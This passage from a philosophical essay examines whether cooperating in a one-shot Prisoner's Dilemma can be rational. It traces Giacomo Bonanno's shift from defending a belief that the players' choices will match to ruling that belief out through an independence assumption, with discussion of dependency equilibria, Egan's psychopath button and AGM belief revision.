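More recent papers generalize dependency equilibria or make them easier to compute. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software that calculates the equations these equilibria satisfy. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) uses a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on one another, giving a range of cases between Nash and dependency equilibria. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), on multi-agent learning, introduces a new equilibrium concept and shows that a version with correlated signals covers every dependency equilibrium. None of these results helps determine whether a player is justified in holding the expectations that make cooperation stable.

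### What a believer in a common cause expects from defecting

Causal decision theorists often treat a choice as an intervention, cut off from any prior causes. If players think of their choices this way, they can't also think the choices have a common cause, and a player's choice is evidence only about its effects. Spohn and colleagues reply that decision theory itself has to treat a person's beliefs and desires as the cause of her action. Two players' beliefs and desires could have influenced each other before the game.

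Suppose this is right, and Player 1 is sure both players will cooperate because of their shared history. If she learned that she was going to defect, she would conclude that this history had led both of them to defect, and she would expect a payoff of 1. But she also accepts that her choice doesn't influence Player 2's. If she switched to defecting while their history stayed as it is, he would still cooperate and she would get 3.

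Bonanno's two ways of modeling her beliefs therefore lead to different conclusions about whether her cooperation is rational. Take three states: α, where both cooperate; β, where both defect; and δ, where she defects alone. She knows that she is at α. When she supposes that she defects, her disposition to revise her beliefs takes her to β, which violates the condition IND1-subj and makes her cooperation rational. The causal selection function takes her to δ, which satisfies IND2-subj and makes her cooperation irrational. As with Lewis, Bonanno's equivalence between the two approaches fails here, because her response to the supposition comes from her beliefs about evidence, not her beliefs about causes. This argument is an inference from his definitions, not an objection from his critics, and it leads back to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

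Bonanno's basic definition of rationality seems to favor the causal side, since it depends on what the player believes another action *would yield*, and this player believes that defecting would yield 3. By that definition, she is rational in cooperating only if she believes that Player 2 would switch if she did. A common cause can justify her in expecting the choices to match, but it gives her no reason to believe that her switching would change Player 2's choice.

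Spohn accepts that the players are free to break the link between their choices, and says that they defect if they do. But a player who is confident that the other will cooperate gains by breaking it, since she gets 3 instead of 2. Spohn's answer relies on what he calls reflexive decision models, which include the player's own decision situation among the causes, but he only sketches them in the 2007 paper. In the later manuscript, Spohn and colleagues ask whether a player would be content with her state of mind, given what each possible state indicates about the other player. A cooperative player has good reason to be content, because her cooperativeness is a sign that the other player is cooperative too. It doesn't follow that she should cooperate once his state of mind is settled. Spohn and colleagues note that dependency equilibria correspond naturally to evidential decision theory, but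 they take no side in the dispute.

### Players who think a switch might be noticed

A player can also reject independence because she thinks her choice might affect the other's. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued carries a large penalty *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and thinks there is a probability ε that a decision to sue will leak, in which case the other firm will sue as well. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless there is a leak, suing brings *r* − ε*p* on average, so neither firm sues if ε*p* is greater than *r*. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, a leak probability of just over 1 percent is enough to deter them.

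With Bonanno's payoffs, the risk of detection has to be much larger. If a player expects Player 2 to cooperate unless he detects her defection, she gets 3 − 2ε on average by defecting, so she should cooperate only if ε is greater than one half.

Halpern and Pass also work out what players may do if they are rational, believe that the others would still be rational even if they themselves switched strategies, believe that the others believe this too, and so on. If a switch may change what the others do, these assumptions exclude a strategy only when its best payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, counting only strategies not already excluded. Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its best payoff is 2 and defection's worst is 1. If a switch leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, only defection survives, as in the standard analysis.

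A causal decision theorist can accept the firms' reasoning, because each firm thinks that suing might cause the other to sue. But Harper and Stalnaker took the payoff table to mean that the players choose in complete ignorance of each other, and the firms no longer do. Spohn's players still do, so it is harder for them to explain why they don't defect.

### Bonanno's verdict

Bonanno concludes that one might criticize the matching belief as implausible or far-fetched, but that it is "not necessarily irrational". He doesn't say that the belief is usually true, or that a player who lacks it should cooperate.

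In his review of the 2015 volume, van Basshuysen lists Bonanno with David Gauthier and Martin Peterson as contributors who hold that cooperation in a one-shot game can be rational, though it may not always be. Bonanno's chapter argues that cooperation is rational for a player who has the matching belief, and that she need not be irrational to have it. He keeps the single game and the ordinary standard of choosing what one expects to be best, while the other two depart further from the standard theory. Gauthier replaces the maximizing of one's own payoff with a standard of mutual benefit. Peterson models each player as a group of subagents who are likely to meet again, which turns the single game into a repeated one.

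His verdict is also consistent with the belief being irrational in some cases. He allows that one can fault a belief for lack of evidence. A player who knows nothing about her opponent except that he faces the same payoffs has little evidence that he will do what she does, though longtime partners in crime have more.

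## Bonanno's later theory of deliberation, which rules the belief out

The models in Bonanno's chapter need a selection function because they assume that a player already knows which action she is taking. Near the end of the chapter, Bonanno suggests dropping this assumption. While a player is still deliberating, her beliefs can leave every action open. She then has beliefs about what follows from each action, so one can judge her choice without counterfactuals.

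### Beliefs that leave the choice open

Several philosophers and decision theorists have held that a person can't deliberate about a choice she can already predict. Isaac Levi summarized this as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should not contain the agent's probabilities for her own acts. Itzhak Gilboa applies the restriction only at the moment of choice. He says a person can be quite sure that she won't jump out of the window tomorrow, because tomorrow's decision in effect belongs to a different "agent" of the same person.

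Bonanno lists James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Martin Peterson among the critics of this view, and notes that Duncan Luce thought it sometimes made sense to assign probabilities to one's own choices. Gilboa's example also raises a doubt about present choices, since someone standing next to the window now is presumably just as sure that she won't jump. Bonanno himself requires only that a deliberating player treat each available action as possible, and doesn't ask how likely she thinks it is.

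Beliefs of this kind change how one judges a choice. In the chapter's two-state model, Player 1 has one set of beliefs in the state where both players cooperate and another in the state where both defect. If she is still deliberating, she has the same beliefs in both states and considers both possible. By the thin definition, she is then rational in the state where she cooperates and irrational in the state where she defects. While deliberating, she can't know that her choice will be rational, because she doesn't know what it will be.

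Between 2013 and 2022, Bonanno used such pre-choice beliefs in several papers on sequential games to analyze rational play without counterfactuals.

### "Either I don't do it, or this happens"

In *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, Bonanno (2020) applies the idea to decisions in general. *Erkenntnis* published the paper online in 2021 and in print in 2023. Each state in his model specifies an environment, an action and an outcome. The environment consists of the relevant facts the person doesn't choose, and together with her action it determines the outcome.

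His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in a hotel in Italy. One tap has no label and the other has a "c", which Bob takes to mean "cold" but which stands for *caldo*, Italian for "hot". The environment is the plumbing, and Bob is wrong about it. He considers two states possible, one in which he turns on the unlabeled tap and gets hot water, and one in which he turns on the other and gets cold. Given these beliefs, it is rational for him to choose the unlabeled tap, although the water will be cold.

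Bonanno reads "if I do *a*, the outcome will be *x*" as a *material conditional*, which means "either I don't do *a*, or the outcome is *x*". This reading is usually a poor guide to action, because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Someone who is certain that she won't defect would believe every claim that starts with "if I defect", including "if I defect, I will win a million dollars". Bonanno prevents this with an assumption he calls A1, which requires that, for each available action, she considers possible at least one state in which she takes it. She then believes that defecting will bring her 1 only if she gets 1 in every state she considers possible in which she defects.

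Material conditionals are also simpler than counterfactuals, since they don't require a ranking of states by similarity. A reviewer objected that the material conditional is the hardest account of ordinary "if" sentences to defend. In reply, Bonanno claims only that material conditionals are enough to model what deliberation requires, not that they describe how people understand their own sentences.

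Once a player has chosen an action, she rules out every state she previously considered possible in which she does something else. A1 then no longer holds, and material conditionals about the other actions become trivially true. Bonanno therefore treats "if I were to defect, I would get 1" as a restatement of what she believed before she chose. In the 2015 chapter, a player is happy to have cooperated because she thinks Player 2 would have defected if she had. On the later theory, she can say this only if she already believed, while deliberating, that Player 2 would defect if she did.

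### Why the belief fails assumption (I)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1's environment is Player 2's choice. Suppose Player 1 considers only two states possible, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. She satisfies A1, because she cooperates in one state and defects in the other. She believes she will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so cooperating is rational. Pre-choice beliefs and material conditionals therefore don't exclude the matching belief.

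A further assumption, called (I) for "independence", does exclude it. If a person considers it possible that she takes some action in a given environment, she must also consider it possible that she takes any other available action in that environment. Write E(ω, *a*) for the environments she considers possible at state ω if she takes action *a*. The assumption is that, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

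E(ω, *a*) = E(ω, *b*)

If *a* is cooperation and *b* is defection, then for the matching believer the left side contains only cooperation by Player 2 and the right side contains only defection. To satisfy (I), she must either also consider the two mismatched outcomes possible or be certain of what he will do.

| What Player 1 considers possible | Payoff if she cooperates | Payoff if she defects | Satisfies (I)? |
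|---|---|---|---|
| Only matching choices | 2 | 1 | no |
| All four outcomes | 2 or 0 | 3 or 1 | yes |
| Only outcomes where Player 2 cooperates | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Only outcomes where Player 2 defects | 0 | 1 | yes |

In each row that satisfies (I), defecting is better by 1 whatever Player 2 does. When all four outcomes are possible, this result depends on comparing the actions within each environment, as Bonanno does. If he compared every possible payoff from cooperating with every possible payoff from defecting, neither action would be clearly better, because the best payoff from cooperating is higher than the worst from defecting.

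Bonanno gives the matching belief as an example of what (I) rules out. Another example is the belief, in Newcomb's problem, that the opaque box will be empty if one takes both boxes and full if one takes only that box.

(I) does not rule out cooperation once players assign probabilities. A player who believes that Player 2's choice will match hers with probability 0.9 satisfies (I), since she considers both of Player 2's choices possible whichever action she considers. But she still cooperates, because her expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Bonanno therefore adopts a stronger version, (I\*), which requires her to assign the same probabilities to the environments whichever action she considers. This restores the causal calculation, in which defecting is always better.

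The probabilities of *outcomes* can still depend on the action. Bonanno imagines a smoker who thinks she has a 70 percent chance of carrying a gene that makes smoking cause cancer. She thinks her chance of cancer is 70 percent if she smokes and zero if she doesn't, but her chance of having the gene is the same either way.

### What an observer may believe about a player

Bonanno's paper also contains a card game that helps show why one might want (I), although he uses it for another purpose. Pete and Gus each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play, doubling his money if his card is higher and losing everything if it is lower. An observer, Zack, sees that Gus has the 2. Zack trusts Pete not to play a losing card, so he concludes, "If Pete plays he will win."

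Zack's belief is reasonable. He considers two states possible, one in which Pete has the 3 and plays, and one in which Pete has the 1 and quits. But if Pete had not looked at his own card and had adopted Zack's beliefs, he would think that playing wins $1,000 more than quitting, and he would play with either card. His beliefs, like the matching believer's, would have the environment vary with the action, so (I) would exclude them.

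Conditionals like Zack's are one reason decision theorists distrust indicative conditionals in deliberation. Krzyżanowska (2020), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, accepts that some indicative conditionals can mislead a person who is deliberating, but argues that many others are helpful and that a theory should distinguish the two kinds.

The card game doesn't settle the case of the twins. Zack's conditional holds because Pete normally looks at his card before deciding. If Pete plays because he believes the conditional, the connection between his card and his choice disappears. The game therefore supports (I) in cases where acting on a correlation would destroy it. The twins' case may be different, since twins who reason alike might still choose alike even if both cooperate because they expect to match.

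### The psychopath and the button

Bonanno's main argument against treating one's own choice as evidence starts from an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live in a world with them than die. A friend remarks that only a psychopath would press it. Egan thinks Paul should not press the button, because pressing it would be evidence that he is a psychopath and so would die too.

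In Bonanno's version, the friend comes in later. Paul reviews his life, becomes convinced that he is not a psychopath, and plans to press. His friend then tells him about a study in which a reliable test identified the psychopaths. Beforehand, every one of them had been sure that he was not a psychopath. Only a fraction *q* of the other subjects had been that sure. If *p* is the proportion of psychopaths among all the subjects, then the proportion among those who were sure is

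p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.1. The result is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, so Paul's confidence raises the probability that he is a psychopath from 10 percent to about 53 percent. If he takes this seriously, he may well decide not to press.

The friend also reports that the experimenters put the subjects in front of a fake button. All the psychopaths pressed it, and so did some, but not all, of the others. Not pressing is therefore conclusive evidence that Paul is not a psychopath. If he treats his new plan not to press as evidence, he will conclude that he is safe, so he should press after all. Bonanno finds this circle "strongly suggestive" that a theory of deliberation should not let people treat their beliefs or actions as evidence. Paul may still take into account the base rate *p*, which is a fact about the population.

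The first of two objections to the argument is that Paul's confidence and his plan are different kinds of evidence. Bonanno quotes the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who argued that a person who is really making a choice has to regard it as free, and so can't regard it as evidence. That gives Paul a reason not to learn about himself from his plan, but he could still learn from a conviction he already has, as a patient might learn from a symptom. So he could accept the 53 percent and ignore the second report.

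The circle also depends on a step that evidential decision theory doesn't take. Paul works out how likely he is to be a psychopath if he *doesn't* press, and then uses that figure to decide whether pressing is safe. An evidential theorist would evaluate pressing by how likely he is to be a psychopath if he *does* press. Suppose Paul's initial chance of being a psychopath is 53 percent, and half of the non-psychopaths who share his confidence press. His chance of being a psychopath given that he presses is then about 69 percent, so he compares a 69 percent chance of dying with certain survival alongside the psychopaths. If he is sufficiently afraid of death, he doesn't press, and the news that he is not a psychopath gives him no reason to change his mind.

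In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even Paul's way of reasoning settles on defection instead of going in a circle. A player who expects a match with probability 0.9 and plans to cooperate believes that Player 2 will cooperate with probability 0.9. If she holds that probability fixed, she expects 2.8 from defecting and 1.8 from cooperating, so she switches. Her new plan lowers the probability to 0.1, at which she expects 1.2 from defecting and 0.2 from cooperating, so she keeps to defection. An evidential theorist cooperates and has no reason to switch. The circularity is therefore a problem for people who revise their beliefs to fit one plan and then use those beliefs to evaluate another. It is not a general objection to evidential reasoning, and Bonanno needs Kyburg's point about freedom to justify (I) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

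That point is also disputable. Player 1 can believe that she is free to defect, in the sense that nothing would stop her, and still expect her twin to have defected if she does. Besides a belief in freedom, Assumption (I) requires her to consider the mismatched outcomes possible.

### From 2015 to 2021

In the 2015 chapter, Bonanno asked whether rational beliefs must satisfy an independence condition, and concluded that the matching belief was not necessarily irrational. In the later paper, he asks which "rationality" constraints a deliberating person's beliefs should satisfy, and imposes (I) as one of them. He keeps the thin definition of a rational choice, but applies it only to people whose beliefs meet this constraint. He cites the 2015 volume as a source on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but doesn't discuss his own chapter's conclusion.

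Pre-choice beliefs allow the matching belief until one adds assumption (I), so the move to pre-choice beliefs doesn't explain the difference. Assumption (I) serves the same purpose as the condition IND1-subj in the chapter, and (I\*) serves the same purpose as Shin's axiom.

He also treats common causes differently. In 2015, he cited them to defend the matching belief. In the later paper, (I) rules out a belief that the action determines the environment, which is how Bonanno now classifies the matching belief. It also rules out a belief that the environment determines the action, so he can't defend the matching belief by appealing to the players' shared history. He still allows the environment to affect a person's desires, as when a gene makes smoking more attractive, but leaves the details to future research.

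In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno (2021) similarly criticizes a belief that a first player might hold when the second player doesn't see her move. If she believes that he will respond differently to her two possible actions, her belief is "causally flawed" and can be considered irrational, because her move can't affect his. Yet in the same paper, Bonanno accepts that a third player can reasonably think that some hidden common factor led two others to depart from their expected moves. In 2015, Bonanno had used this kind of belief about other people to defend a player's belief that her own choice matches her opponent's.

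In the 2021 working paper, cooperation can still be rational even without causally flawed beliefs. Under its definition of rationality, a first mover's action is irrational only if every payoff she considers possible from it is lower than every payoff she considers possible from some other action. If Player 1 moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and is unsure what Player 2 will do, cooperating might bring her 2 and defecting might bring her 1, so cooperating counts as rational. The *Erkenntnis* paper rules this out by comparing payoffs within each environment.

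### Revision through believed conditionals

Bonanno's more recent work returns to selection functions. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, defines what a person would believe after a revision by the conditionals she believes beforehand. Let B(s) be the states she considers possible at *s*, and let ‖φ‖ be the set of states where φ is true. After revising by φ, she believes ψ exactly when

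f(s′, ‖φ‖) ⊆ ‖ψ‖ for every s′ in B(s)

In words, she already believes that if φ were the case, ψ would be too. The 2015 chapter linked its two constructions in the same way, but it didn't establish when beliefs formed this way obey the AGM rules. The new paper identifies the properties that the selection function and the beliefs must have, and proves that every AGM revision function comes from some model with these properties. It also proves a parallel result, with weaker properties, for belief update, which allows for changes in the world.

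The difference between revision and update bears on the matching belief. Bonanno imagines an agent who believes that the lights in two rooms, A and B, are either both on or both off. A snapshot shows that the light in B is on, so under the AGM rules the agent concludes that the light in A is on too. Suppose instead that the agent sees a robot enter room B and trigger its motion-activated light. The light in A may then be on or off, because the robot did nothing to it.

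The lights can stand for the two players' choices. A deliberating player who considers only matching outcomes possible supposes that she defects. If she treats this supposition like the snapshot, she concludes that Player 2 defects too. If she treats it like the robot, she allows that he may still be cooperating, which would be a mismatched outcome.

A follow-up, *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision* (Bonanno 2025), matches each AGM axiom with an axiom about belief and conditionals. *Supposing versus learning* gives one of these as an example. If a person considers φ possible and believes the material conditional "either not φ, or ψ", she also believes "if φ were the case, ψ would be the case". Assumption A1 ensures that a deliberating player considers her own defection possible. If she also believes that either she won't defect or Player 2 will, the axiom commits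 her to believing that he would defect if she did. A causal decision theorist would reject that inference, and belief update doesn't require it.

In both the 2025 article and *Supposing versus learning*, Bonanno argues that one can read the AGM theory as an account of supposing something rather than learning it. He discusses Robert Stalnaker's example of a general who is a good judge of bravery and sends only brave men into battle. I think Private Jones is a coward, so I believe that if he were sent into battle, he would run away. But if I learned that he *had* been sent, I would conclude that he was brave. A supposition needs no explanation, so I can keep my opinion of Jones, but when I learn something that contradicts my beliefs, I look for what I got wrong.

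A player who is sure that both she and her twin will cooperate can likewise suppose that she defects without asking what would have led her to do it. She still has to give up either her belief that he will cooperate or her belief that they will choose alike. Because she has ruled out her own defection, the axiom about material conditionals doesn't apply, and the AGM rules allow her to give up either one.
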